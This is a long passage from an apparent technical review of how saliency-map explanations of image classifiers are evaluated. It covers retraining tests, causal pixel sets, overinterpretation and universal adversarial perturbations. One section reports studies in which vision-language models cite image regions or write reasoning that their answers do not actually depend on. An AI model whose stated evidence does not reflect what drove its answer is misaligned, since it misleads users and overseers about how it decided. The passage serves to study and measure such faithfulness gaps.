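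Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues left the reason to future work, but noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely spread pixels.

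That may explain much of it. A retrained network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so scattered holes remove less information than a compact one. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found some support for this on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, and the researchers suspected this was because its maps were smooth. When they smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a test that uses less computation because it fills the holes from neighbouring pixels instead of retraining.

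A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognises cats by the left ear alone, although the right ear would work just as well. A correct map marks the left ear. A new network trained on pictures without that ear learns to use the right one, so its accuracy stays the same and the correct map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate another model and that redundant features can hide an effect. They reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too, and that redundancy should show up as a sudden fall once the last copy is removed. This is a reasonable defence of maps that pass the test, but it gives little support to the correct map of the left ear.

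Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data, and the results show how the original model and the retrained one differ. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy didn't change until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR.

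But all 16 features also contained the same random noise. The 12 "uninformative" features were suppressors, like the wall in the lamp example. The original model used them to subtract the noise from the other four, so it really did get worse without them. The retrained model didn't need them because it could cancel the noise using the four remaining features alone. Both tests were therefore correct, since the one without retraining measured what the original model used and ROAR measured where the information was.

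### Pictures with a known answer

The great advantage of the artificial data was that its makers knew the right answer. Several benchmarks are attempts to achieve this with pictures.

The simplest test uses a grid image. Researchers tile, say, four photographs of different classes into one picture, compute the map for one class and measure how much of the positive score lands in that class's cell. An ordinary network may still use the other cells, so a score there isn't necessarily a mistake. In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele solved this problem by changing the network so that each class score depended on only one cell, which makes any map score in another cell an error. Grad-CAM can make this error because it applies a single weight to each whole feature map, including cells that have no connection to the class score.

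FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023, is a dataset of computer-drawn birds. The software can leave out the beak, eyes, feet, tail or wings and draw the background in their place. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a test picture of a bird without a tail resembles pictures used in training. The researchers can then compare the effect of removing each part with the importance the map assigns to it. This nearly solves the problem of the unnatural mask, but it relies on cartoon birds.

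AttributionLab, also from 2023, sets a network's weights by hand and makes data to match, so the pixels the network uses are known without testing it. A method that fails on such a simple network is hard to trust on a complicated one. Passing is weaker evidence that a method works, because trained networks mix their features in ways that nobody would design.

The object outlines that come with many photo collections are not necessarily the right answer for a saliency map. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, compared maps for a ResNet-50 with the outlines in Pascal VOC 2012. They divided the area that map and object share by the total area the two cover. Grad-CAM scored 0.70 and Integrated Gradients 0.55. VarGrad, one of the two top methods in ROAR, tied with KernelSHAP for last place at 0.40.

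This kind of score is useful to someone who wants to find objects, but it isn't evidence that a map is faithful to the classifier. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark rather than the horse, so its map was right but would have scored close to zero against the horse's outline. A program that traced every object perfectly without using the classifier would score close to 1. Even a model that does use the object may rely on only part of it. Somani and Prasad found maps that covered only a bird's beak or belly, which makes them poor outlines, but they may still show correctly what the classifier used. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, who use localisation scores themselves, accept that a faithful map will score poorly when the model relies on context.

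### A separate score for each question

The boat example suggested that a map can fail a deletion test because it answers a different question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) base their proposal on this point in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, an AAAI paper. They argue that three different questions, "Why a husky?", "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and "Why a dog?", each need their own map and score.

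Suppose a model knows only two breeds of dog and gives a photograph 0.6 for "husky" and 0.3 for "malamute". Someone masks the eyes, and the numbers change to 0.2 and 0.7. By an ordinary deletion test for "husky", the eyes mattered a great deal. But the model is as sure as before that it sees a dog. For "why a dog?", Elisha and colleagues average the fall in probability over all classes in the group $G$:

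$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{k \in G} \big[ f_k(x) - f_k(x_\alpha) \big]$$

Let $f_k$ be the probability of class $k$, and let $x_\alpha$ be the picture after the top share $\alpha$ of its pixels has turned black. For "why a dog and not a cat?", the test takes the mean of the average fall among the dog classes and the average rise among the cat classes. In the example, this mean is $(0.4 - 0.4)/2 = 0$, so the eyes don't explain why the model saw a dog. Plotting the mean against $\alpha$ gives a curve, and the final score is the area under it from 10% to 90%. For two single classes, a different score measures how far the winning class stays ahead when the pixels that favour the runner-up are masked.

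The choice of question changes the ranking slightly. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored better than SHAP on ordinary deletion (18.45 against 20.29, where lower is better), but SHAP scored better on the group question (33.16 against 27.64, where higher is better). Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method that three of the four authors helped invent, came first on all four new scores.

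The distinction between questions seems right, but the scores are less convincing. The main results include no random map for comparison. When Elisha and colleagues' own method came only third on an older contrastive measure, they took this as a sign that the measure was faulty, which makes it hard to see what result could have counted against the method. The score for two single classes doesn't subtract the winner's initial lead, so masking an empty corner would also score well on a picture where the model was very sure. The masks are also still black. Elisha and colleagues report that blur and noise gave the same trends, which is reassuring about the colour but doesn't address the concern that masked pictures are unfamiliar to the model.

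### How far the scores agree

These tests rank the methods differently, though they should largely agree if they all measured faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method at the top of one ranking was often at the bottom of another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also finds that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion produce different rankings.

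*DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations for models that process documents, found more mixed results. Five of its faithfulness measures agreed strongly with one another, and a sixth agreed moderately with those five, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. Two did not correlate with the other measures. Measures that alter the input in similar ways should agree to some extent, and their agreement doesn't rule out a shared fault.

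A bad map can also score well. Poppi and colleagues made a deliberately absurd one, Fake-CAM, and it beat leading methods on existing measures. One way for a bad map to score well is to exploit average drop, which measures how much confidence the model loses when everything outside the highlighted region is hidden. If the map highlights nearly the whole picture, almost nothing is hidden and the model loses hardly any confidence. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave average drop out of their evaluation because of a known flaw, while the bark study still reports it. These measures may still be useful, but a single good score is weak evidence, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third measure were all poor predictors of whether a map helps people in practice.

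### Regions that a model cites itself

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can be trained to indicate which parts of a picture support their answers. Some write out their reasoning step by step and give the coordinates of a box for each step. The model produces these boxes as part of its answer, so they aren't saliency maps, but readers will interpret them the same way. They can also be tested the same way, by removing the boxed region and checking whether the answer changes.

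In *H-GRPO* (2026), covering the regions that a small model had marked with boxes lowered its accuracy by 11 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions about spatial relations. Covering an equally large area elsewhere might also have lowered it, so we can't count the whole drop as evidence that the model relied on the marked regions.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, ran a more careful test on small models that answer questions about videos. They recorded each model's answers and its boxes, then ran it again with those boxes blacked out, and a third time with boxes of the same size blacked out at random places in the same frames. They counted how many of the originally correct answers became wrong in the second and third runs.

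| What they blacked out | Cited region | Same area elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes, CLEVRER (computer-made videos of colliding shapes) | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Cited boxes, NExT-QA (real videos) | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| The cited people or things in every frame, NExT-QA | 10.2% | 5.5% |

The answers depended on the cited boxes about twice as much as on other places in the artificial videos, but hardly more than on other places in the real ones. Many of the answers about real videos didn't need the video at all, but the difference was still small (4.5% against 3.9%) among those that changed when the whole video was blacked out. When a person checked the boxes, only 52% were on the thing the model had named. Poor placement isn't the main reason for the small difference, though, because the difference was still close to zero where a separate object detector confirmed every box.

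The third row suggests a better explanation, which is that the model could look at another frame when the box was blacked out. A citation covered two of the 16 frames that the model saw, while the thing it named was visible in 14 of them on average. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy point out that their test can't distinguish a model that ignores the box from one that uses it and, once it is blacked out, finds the same content elsewhere. The two white ears pose the same problem, because removing either one changes nothing. The researchers also warn that a positive result doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer. On the artificial videos, models that wrote no reasoning also depended on the relevant objects.

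The models had two to three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers used noisy labels to train them to cite boxes. So the result shows that a citation can look right without the answer depending on it, but it doesn't show how common this is in larger models.

Masking can have a much larger effect when the evidence appears only once. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) used V\* Bench, a test with questions about small details in large photographs. Masking the regions with the most attention cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. The masked regions came from the model's attention rather than its own statements, so in this respect the result is closer to a deletion test of an ordinary saliency map, and it supports the map.

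In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmark to test DeepEyes, a model that enlarges part of the picture before it answers. When they replaced the enlarged part with a wrong one, accuracy fell by about one point, which was within chance. When they instead put mistakes into the written reasoning, accuracy fell by 13 points. The model evidently didn't need the part it had chosen to enlarge, though it may have found the detail in the full photograph, which it still had.

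Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, edit the picture instead of covering part of it with a black box. If a model's stated reason for identifying a tennis racket is its strings, they replace the strings with a solid surface and ask again. The edited photograph looks far more natural than a masked one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the six models they tested, and its answer and explanation both fitted the edited picture about 60% of the time. But this score measures whether the model describes the new picture consistently, and a model that still mentions strings may have failed to detect that they were gone.

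## Is the highlighted pattern the cause of the decision?

Saying that a network answered "boat" because of the hull implies that it would have answered differently without the hull. Masking the hull and running the network again tests this. But the same test would find no role for either of the two white ears, because masking one changes nothing, even though masking both would change the answer. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of cause in 2005 that handles such cases, and Halpern revised it in 2015. Hana Chockler, David Kelly and their colleagues have since applied it to image classifiers.

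### When one event causes another

The simplest way to test whether something caused an outcome is to ask if the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, retell a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

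Halpern and Pearl solve this by holding some facts fixed during the test. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause.

In symbols, let $X = x$ be the supposed cause, which may combine several variables, and let $\varphi$ be the outcome. $M$ is a model of what depends on what, and $u$ stands for the circumstances. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

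1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both really happened.
2. There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a (possibly empty) set $W$ of other variables with actual values $w$, such that the outcome fails when $X$ changes and $W$ stays fixed: $(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\, \neg\varphi$.
3. No smaller part of $X$ would be enough for condition 2.

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give each pixel a variable that is 1 if visible and 0 if masked. The outcome $O$ is 1 if the network gives the partly masked picture the same class as the whole picture, and 0 otherwise. The method treats the network as a single step from pixels to outcome, so it needs no access to the network's layers or gradients.

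Masking one pixel doesn't change any other pixel, so nothing in this model corresponds to Suzy's rock getting in the way of Billy's. Holding other pixels fixed therefore makes no difference, and the definition reduces to the simple but-for test, applied to sets of pixels. Chockler and colleagues argue that treating pixels as independent is accurate and not merely convenient, because a person who walks in front of a bus doesn't alter the pixels that still show the bus. Chockler and Halpern had been less sure, and thought good explanations would have to account for causal links between pixels.

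Whether to treat pixels as independent depends on the question. The assumption is right for asking how the network responds to a file, because the network receives only a grid of numbers and anyone can change one without changing the rest. It doesn't work for asking what the network would have answered if the scene had been different, because parts of a scene change together. If a boat in the photo had had no mast, for example, the mast's reflection in the water would have been missing too.

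### Enough, needed, or both

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) distinguish three kinds of pixel set. Let $N(x)$ be the class the network gives to picture $x$. Let $x_S$ be the picture with only the pixels in $S$ visible, and $x_{-S}$ the picture with only those pixels masked.

- **Sufficient set:** $N(x_S) = N(x)$. These pixels alone give the original class.
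- **Necessary set:** $N(x_{-S}) \neq N(x)$. Masking these pixels changes the class.
- **Complete set:** $S$ meets both conditions.

In each case, no smaller part of $S$ may meet the requirement on its own. A quite different set that meets it might still have fewer pixels.

In the boat example with black masking, the hull alone gives "boat" (1.0 against 0.8 for "lake"), and masking the hull gives "lake". The hull is therefore sufficient, necessary and complete. In an election described by Chockler and Halpern, the sufficient and necessary sets differ. A candidate needs one vote to win, voters A and C vote for the candidate, and B abstains. Either vote is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the other would still have decided the election. Only the two votes together form a necessary set, and by the Halpern–Pearl definition the pair is the actual cause of the win, with each vote a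 part of it. Likewise, either of the two white ears is sufficient, but only the pair is necessary, and the pair is the actual cause of the model's decision.

So the necessary set is an actual cause of the original output, while a sufficient set need not be. In an appendix, Chockler and colleagues state that when the whole picture is masked, the masking of a sufficient set's pixels is an actual cause of the network's *not* giving the original class. This claim is about the masked picture, but it is easy to mistake for one about the photograph. Halpern's definition of explanation fits sufficient sets better. Roughly, an explanation must guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration, and some part of it must belong to an actual cause. By this definition, A's vote counts as an explanation of the win, even though it isn't the whole cause.

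A necessary set can show what a detail contributed to a decision. When Kelly and Chockler masked a complete set in a photograph of a colobus monkey, a ResNet-50 classified the image as a guenon, another monkey. The rest of the picture was still enough to identify the animal as some kind of monkey. They conclude that the network used the muzzle to narrow the answer to "colobus".

A set of pixels can be sufficient for a label even when the network's confidence in that label is very low. The same network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with 60% confidence. It gave a small sufficient set the same label with only 4% confidence, which can be the highest value when 1,000 classes share the total. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require a minimum share of the original confidence. With that requirement, a complete set reached 76%, more than the whole photograph, and masking it changed the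 label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence down to exactly 60%, they had to add pixels until the set covered 82% of the photograph. The network also labelled the added pixels "washbasin" on their own, even though adding them to the set lowered its confidence.

Finding exact sets is impractical. Even checking that a given set is sufficient and has nothing superfluous is co-NP-complete, which means that every known method may need a search that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Chockler and colleagues wrote a program called ReX that looks for approximate sets. It cuts the picture at random into four rectangles, runs the network on the 15 possible combinations of visible rectangles, and cuts up the successful ones further. It repeats this 20 times with different cuts and averages the results into a map of responsibility. In theory, a pixel's responsibility is

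$$r_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}$$

where $S_i$ is the smallest sufficient set that contains pixel $i$. A pixel that is enough alone scores 1, and one that needs 49 others scores 1/50. The program then reveals pixels on a blank picture, highest responsibility first, until the original class appears.

The program produces a saliency map and a set of pixels that the network has classified the same way as the photograph. It stops as soon as it finds such a set and doesn't check that every pixel in it is needed, so the set only approximately meets the third condition in the definition of cause.

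### The ladybug that turned into a newt

Kelly and Chockler show that a model's answer can change when more of an image becomes visible. A ResNet-50 classified a whole photograph as "ladybug" and gave the same answer when only a small set of its pixels was visible. When a few more pixels from the photograph were added to that set, the answer changed to "adolescent newt". (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in a caption and 20 in the text.)

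A classifier is monotonic if, whenever part of an image is enough for a conclusion, adding more of the image can't change that conclusion. Image classifiers are not monotonic, as a simple example shows. Suppose an image has three parts, and each adds a fixed amount to the class scores. The wing adds 2 to "ladybug" and 1 to "newt", the leaf adds 1 and 3, and the head adds 4 and 0. A third class, "curtain", always scores 1.

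| Visible parts | Ladybug | Newt | Curtain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | curtain |
| Wing | 2 | 1 | 1 | ladybug |
| Wing and leaf | 3 | 4 | 1 | newt |
| Wing, leaf and head | 7 | 4 | 1 | ladybug |

Each part, including the leaf, raises the ladybug score. Adding the leaf still changes the answer to "newt", because it raises the newt score more and the model picks the class with the highest score. In a real network, the added pixels can also form new shapes with the pixels already shown or with the edges of the mask.

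In this example the wing is sufficient, but the head is the only part whose masking changes the answer, so a sufficient set and a necessary set don't have to overlap. The same must be true of the real ladybug. Masking everything except the sufficient set and the few extra pixels changes the answer to "newt", so the masked area must contain a necessary set, and that set shares no pixels with the one that was enough for "ladybug". This couldn't happen in a monotonic classifier, because every sufficient set would overlap with every necessary one.

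The washbasin and the ladybug are single pictures, but Chockler and colleagues also report averages from the insertion test, with confidence measured as a share of the model's confidence in the whole picture. For a ResNet-50 on photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, the average area under the curve was 1.22, so the model was often more confident in partial pictures than in complete ones. For a vision transformer, it was 0.70. The transformer may still be non-monotonic, but the effect was too weak to show in its average.

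A claim such as "these pixels were enough for 'ladybug'" therefore needs the qualifier "with everything else masked". Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of sufficient set, which must produce the original class in a range of situations, for instance no matter which other pixels are visible, and the small ladybug set does not meet that definition.

### How many patterns are enough?

A person could recognise a cat from its ears and nose, or from its tail and hind paws. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, looked for such alternatives in a ResNet-50. Their program moves a circular window over the responsibility map, tests whether the visible part of the image gives the original class, and then trims that part. They asked for up to ten non-overlapping sufficient sets per photograph.

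| Separate sufficient sets found | Photographs, any confidence | Photographs, at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 2,052 |
| 2 | 688 | 1,216 |
| 3 | 1,048 | 489 |
| 4 | 974 | 135 |
| 5 or more | 880 | 31 |

Of these 3,923 ImageNet photographs, 74% had at least three separate sufficient sets. With the stricter requirement, 48% had at least two. The search isn't exhaustive, so the true percentages may be higher.

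If the sets may overlap, there can be vastly more of them. Chockler and colleagues prove that a picture with $n$ pixels has at most

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

sufficient sets, and that some pictures reach this limit. Their example is a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green, applied to a completely green picture. Any half of the pixels is a sufficient set. With 100 pixels, that makes about $10^{29}$ sets, although no more than two of them can be separate from each other.

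It is hard to speak of "the" dominant pattern when an image contains several sufficient ones. Chockler and colleagues found four separate peaks of responsibility in a photograph of a starfish and extracted a sufficient set of pixels from each. Someone shown only one of these sets would conclude that this arm, or this patch of skin, determined the answer. But masking it may not change the answer, because the other three are still visible. In a monotonic classifier, a necessary set has to include at least one pixel from every sufficient set, so the actual cause of "starfish" would be spread over all four areas. A single highlighted patch could be the whole cause only if no separate patch were also sufficient.

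Looking for alternatives can also uncover mistakes. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient sets included part of the racket, with confidences of about 23%. A third showed only part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 25%. Chockler and colleagues are right to find this worrying, because a network that labels a pair of shorts "racket" has probably learned to associate tennis clothing with rackets. This doesn't show that the shorts determined the label for the whole photograph, where the racket was also visible.

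### Are the brightest pixels enough?

The same procedure can test ordinary saliency maps. Chockler and colleagues took the maps of several methods, revealed the pixels of each photograph from brightest to darkest, and recorded how much of the picture was visible when the original class appeared. These are the averages for ImageNet photographs:

| Map | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|
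| ReX | 3% | 17% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% | 63% |
| LIME | 6% | 22% |
| RISE | 10% | 34% |
| Integrated Gradients | 41% | 47% |
| KernelSHAP | 67% | 55% |

The brightest area of a Grad-CAM map comes close to being enough for the ResNet-50 to produce its answer, but not for the transformer. With Integrated Gradients, both models needed over two fifths of the picture, so a few bright dots on such a map are usually not enough.

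The comparison favours ReX because its ranking is designed to find sufficient sets of pixels, which Integrated Gradients was never meant to do. It also puts scattered pixels at a disadvantage, since they leave no recognisable shape on a blank background. Integrated Gradients did better than ReX on the deletion test (0.18 against 0.34 for the ResNet-50, where lower is better), which suggests that removing its brightest pixels hurts the classification more than showing them alone helps it.

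Chockler and colleagues reject deletion as a measure of a map's quality. A map that marks all four parts of the starfish scores badly because the model keeps predicting the class until the last of them is removed. Their own method scores worse than its competitors on deletion, so they benefit from rejecting the measure, but their argument is sound. Deletion favors maps of pictures with a single dominant pattern, and the counts above suggest that most photographs have several.

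### Patterns that people can't read

The sufficient sets described so far have mostly looked like parts of objects, but Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found sets that did not. They used three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. In each photograph, they replaced one pixel at a time with the average colour, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels, or about 51, remained.

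The remaining 5% of pixels looked like a few coloured specks. Four people classified 100 of these pictures and got 19% right, whereas people get roughly 94% right on the full photographs. A ResNet-18 got 94.8% right, compared with 95.2% on the full photographs, and was slightly more confident on the reduced pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels instead, it did no better than guessing. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network confidently classifies an image from pixels that people find meaningless.

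Other networks classified few images correctly from the same specks. A second ResNet-18, identical except for its random starting point, got 25.8% right, a VGG16 got 27.5%, and a ResNet-20 got 29.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so the specks carried some evidence that the other networks could also use, but most of their effect was specific to the network that had selected them.

Carter and colleagues nevertheless argue that the specks are real statistical patterns in the data. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training picture, and these networks reached 95% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. Networks trained on a random 5% reached only about 51%. But the selected pixels were chosen to support the original network's answer, so their arrangement may reveal that answer, and a new network could learn to use the arrangement. The experiment doesn't distinguish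 this explanation from the new networks learning patterns that were already in the photographs.

In larger ImageNet photographs, the sets of pixels sufficient for the model's decision often lay outside the object. An Inception v3 network could label one photograph "pizza" mainly from the edge of the plate and the table, and another "traffic light" from pixels of sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the selected pixels clustered near the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relied heavily on backgrounds. But they selected these pixels with a faster, gradient-based search, which on CIFAR-10 also favoured the borders more than the slower search did. Both searches return sufficient sets, but the location of those sets seems to depend partly on which search is used.

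The strongest reply came from Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*. They picked four ImageNet photographs and five unrelated labels at random, including "gibbon", "shovel" and "Australian terrier", and ran the gradient-based search on vision transformers. For every combination, they found a sparse set of pixels that the network assigned to the wrong label with high confidence.

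This is less strange given that there are about $10^{87}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and far more in a larger photograph. Choosing among that many masks is almost like drawing a new picture with the old pixels. Carter and colleagues had stressed that, unlike an adversarial example (an image altered on purpose to fool a network), their pictures contained only original pixels. The visible pixels are original, but hiding the others also alters the image, and the search chooses which ones to hide to optimise the network's response.

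If a photograph of a dog contains a set of pixels sufficient for the answer "shovel", then finding a set sufficient for "dog" doesn't show that the network used the pixels in that set when it answered "dog". The strict causal framework doesn't count the "shovel" set as an explanation, because the network never answered "shovel" for the whole picture. But this excludes the set only because of its label, and the "dog" set may be just as much a product of the search.

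The reply is based on only four photographs, and a more telling test would be whether sets for the right label are smaller or easier to find than sets for wrong ones. Some evidence also suggests that the size of the sets reflects something about the network. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for photographs that a network got wrong, although its lower confidence should have made the sets larger. When they trained and tested networks with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out, the sets grew, and accuracy on blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures rose by five to six percentage points.

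A set of pixels is better evidence if masking it also changes the model's answer, which the definition of a complete set requires. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because one way to attack a network is to search for a few pixels whose masking changes its answer. Restricting the search helps. ReX uses rectangles and a single ranking, so it tries far fewer masks than a pixel-by-pixel search and has fewer chances to find one that works by accident. Its results can still be fragile, as the ladybug example shows.

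### What to put in place of the masked pixels

The causal definition turns a loose statement about a bright patch into a claim that anybody can check by running the network, such as "With all other pixels at this value, these pixels give 'ladybug'." Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on what the patch looks like to people. However, the claim doesn't explain how the network reached its answer, and it applies only to the value chosen for the other pixels.

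In the boat example, black masking makes the hull the actual cause of "boat". With white masking, the classifier labels even a completely masked picture "boat", because a white mast adds so much to the score. The sufficient set is then empty, since no pixels need to be visible, and there is no necessary set, since no masking changes the label. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is an empty set whenever the completely masked picture already has the original class.

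This could easily happen with a network that looks for tumours in brain scans. If it labels a scan "no tumour", it may well give a blank scan the same label, and then a sufficient set explains nothing. A tumour could be anywhere, so there is no obvious ranking of pixels to start from. Chockler and Halpern suggest using medical knowledge, for example by finding a net of healthy pixels so fine that even the smallest tumour couldn't fit between them. They also warn that when tumours are rare, almost any pixel value will usually occur with the label "no tumour", so it could pass as a partial explanation. To avoid this, they propose judging explanations against scans of patients with a suspected tumour rather than scans of the general population.

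Kelly and Chockler allow any masking value, including the pixels of another photograph, but set masked pixels to 0 in all their experiments. They prove that shifting all the pixel values and adjusting the network to match leaves the causal sets unchanged, as long as the masking value shifts too. A program that always masks with 0 doesn't shift the masking value, so in the watermark experiment where white became 0, its masks would have changed from black to white.

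One way to avoid the choice is to require that the selected pixels give the original class whatever values the other pixels take. Kelly and Chockler show that these sufficient sets are the same as the abductive explanations studied in logic. But efficient ways to compute them exist only for simple models, such as monotonic or linear ones. Chockler and colleagues add that the results are much less intuitive for images, perhaps because the selected pixels must give the original class even when the others show a perfect picture of something else.

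Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, take a middle course with a method called SEAMS. They fill the masked area with a mixture of two altered copies of the same photograph, one heavily blurred and one distorted by warping, flipping and colour changes. The program then adjusts a mask to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}\Big[\big\| g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde x)) - g(x) \big\|^2\Big] + \lambda \alpha$$

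Here $\tilde x$ is the filled-in picture, $g$ is the output to preserve, and $\mathcal{A}$ stands for random crops, shifts and colour changes. The last term penalises $\alpha$, which controls how much of the picture stays visible. The output has to keep its original value, not just its top class, so keeping washbasin as the top class at 4% confidence would not be enough. The mask also has to work for many slightly different versions of the picture, so an arrangement of specks that depends on exact positions should be less likely to succeed.

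These are improvements, but the masks are sufficient only for this way of filling the gaps. They also depend on which output the user wants to preserve. For the same photograph and network, SEAMS marked different regions depending on whether $g$ was the probability of one class, the network's summary of the whole picture, or its descriptions of the individual patches. SEAMS also often marked different regions of the same photograph for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, although the masks preserved their outputs about equally well.

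## Can a pattern too faint to see decide the output?

A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's output on most images it is added to, although people see no difference in the photographs. Unlike the search for sufficient sets, which hides most of a photograph, it leaves the whole photograph visible. If such a pattern decides the output, the cause covers the whole picture and no part of it stands out.

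### An iguana in every photograph

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, use the term "dominant pattern" in a strict sense. Their pattern $\delta$ has to control the network's output $f$ whatever photograph $x$ it joins:

$$f(x + \delta) = f(\delta) \;\text{ for every photograph } x, \qquad |\delta_i| \le 10 \;\text{ for every brightness value } i$$

Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a change of 10 is nearly invisible. Since no real pattern meets the first condition exactly, the researchers counted how often the model put the photograph with the pattern in the same class as the pattern alone.

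For VGG19, a convolutional network from 2014, that class was "common iguana". The network gave this label to the pattern alone with 100% confidence, and to 92.9% of 10,000 ImageNet test photographs once they contained the pattern. The pattern is a regular texture when magnified.

Most universal perturbations do less than this, because they are designed only to make the answer wrong. The original method from 2017 changed VGG19's answer for 78% of photographs, but the most common answer accounted for only 16% of the altered pictures, so the answers still depended on the photograph.

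To see how the pattern overrides the photograph, Ye and colleagues recorded the output of every ReLU layer for the photograph, the pattern and the two combined, and compared the outputs using the structural similarity index. In deeper layers, the combined picture's activations resembled the photograph's less and the pattern's more. By the 16th ReLU, where the convolutional part of VGG19 ends, the pattern had completely overridden the photograph. The final layers, which assign the class, therefore receive little information about the photograph. In a second experiment that supports this, the researchers kept the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, reaching 87% accuracy. With the old pattern added, the new classifier labelled 99.99% of the pictures "frog".

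Ye and colleagues call these patterns intrinsic features of a network. Their own results make this doubtful, because the class depends on the pictures they used in the search:

| Network | ImageNet photographs | COCO photographs | Artificial images of four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | sock (84%) | church (85%) | brain coral (86%) |
| VGG19 | iguana (93%) | iguana (88%) | spider monkey (55%) |
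| ResNet-152 | theatre curtain (84%) | theatre curtain (84%) | vestment (62%) |
| DenseNet-121 | carton (78%) | theatre curtain (74%) | borzoi (28%) |

Each percentage is the share of altered photographs that the model assigned to the pattern's class. VGG19 evidently has at least two such patterns, and probably many more.

Changing each brightness value by 10 can affect a model's score more than the photograph itself does, because the small changes add up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a linear model adds half of them and subtracts the other half, chosen at random. A pattern that is 10 brighter wherever the model adds and 10 darker wherever it subtracts raises the score by about 1.5 million. If the values in photographs varied independently with a standard deviation of 60, the scores of different photographs would vary by only about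 $60\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 23{,}000$. Real pixels resemble their neighbours and real networks aren't linear, so this calculation is only a partial explanation.

### Which one is the noise?

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue that the network treats the faint pattern as the signal and the photograph as noise, the reverse of how people see them. They measured how well all 1,000 of VGG19's class scores for the photograph with the pattern added correlated with its scores for the photograph alone and for the pattern alone.

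The researchers first checked the measure by adding together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the class of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph whose scores correlated more strongly with the scores for the sum. They then added a universal perturbation made for the class "sea lion" to a photograph. The scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the photograph. Random noise had the opposite effect, and with a moderate amount of it, the correlation with the photograph's scores was still 0.91.

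The reversal was weaker for perturbations that did not target a chosen class. It disappeared for perturbations made for a single photograph, which had little effect on the scores by themselves and formed features only when combined with that photograph. So "the pattern is a feature and the image is noise" describes one kind of perturbation, not adversarial examples in general.

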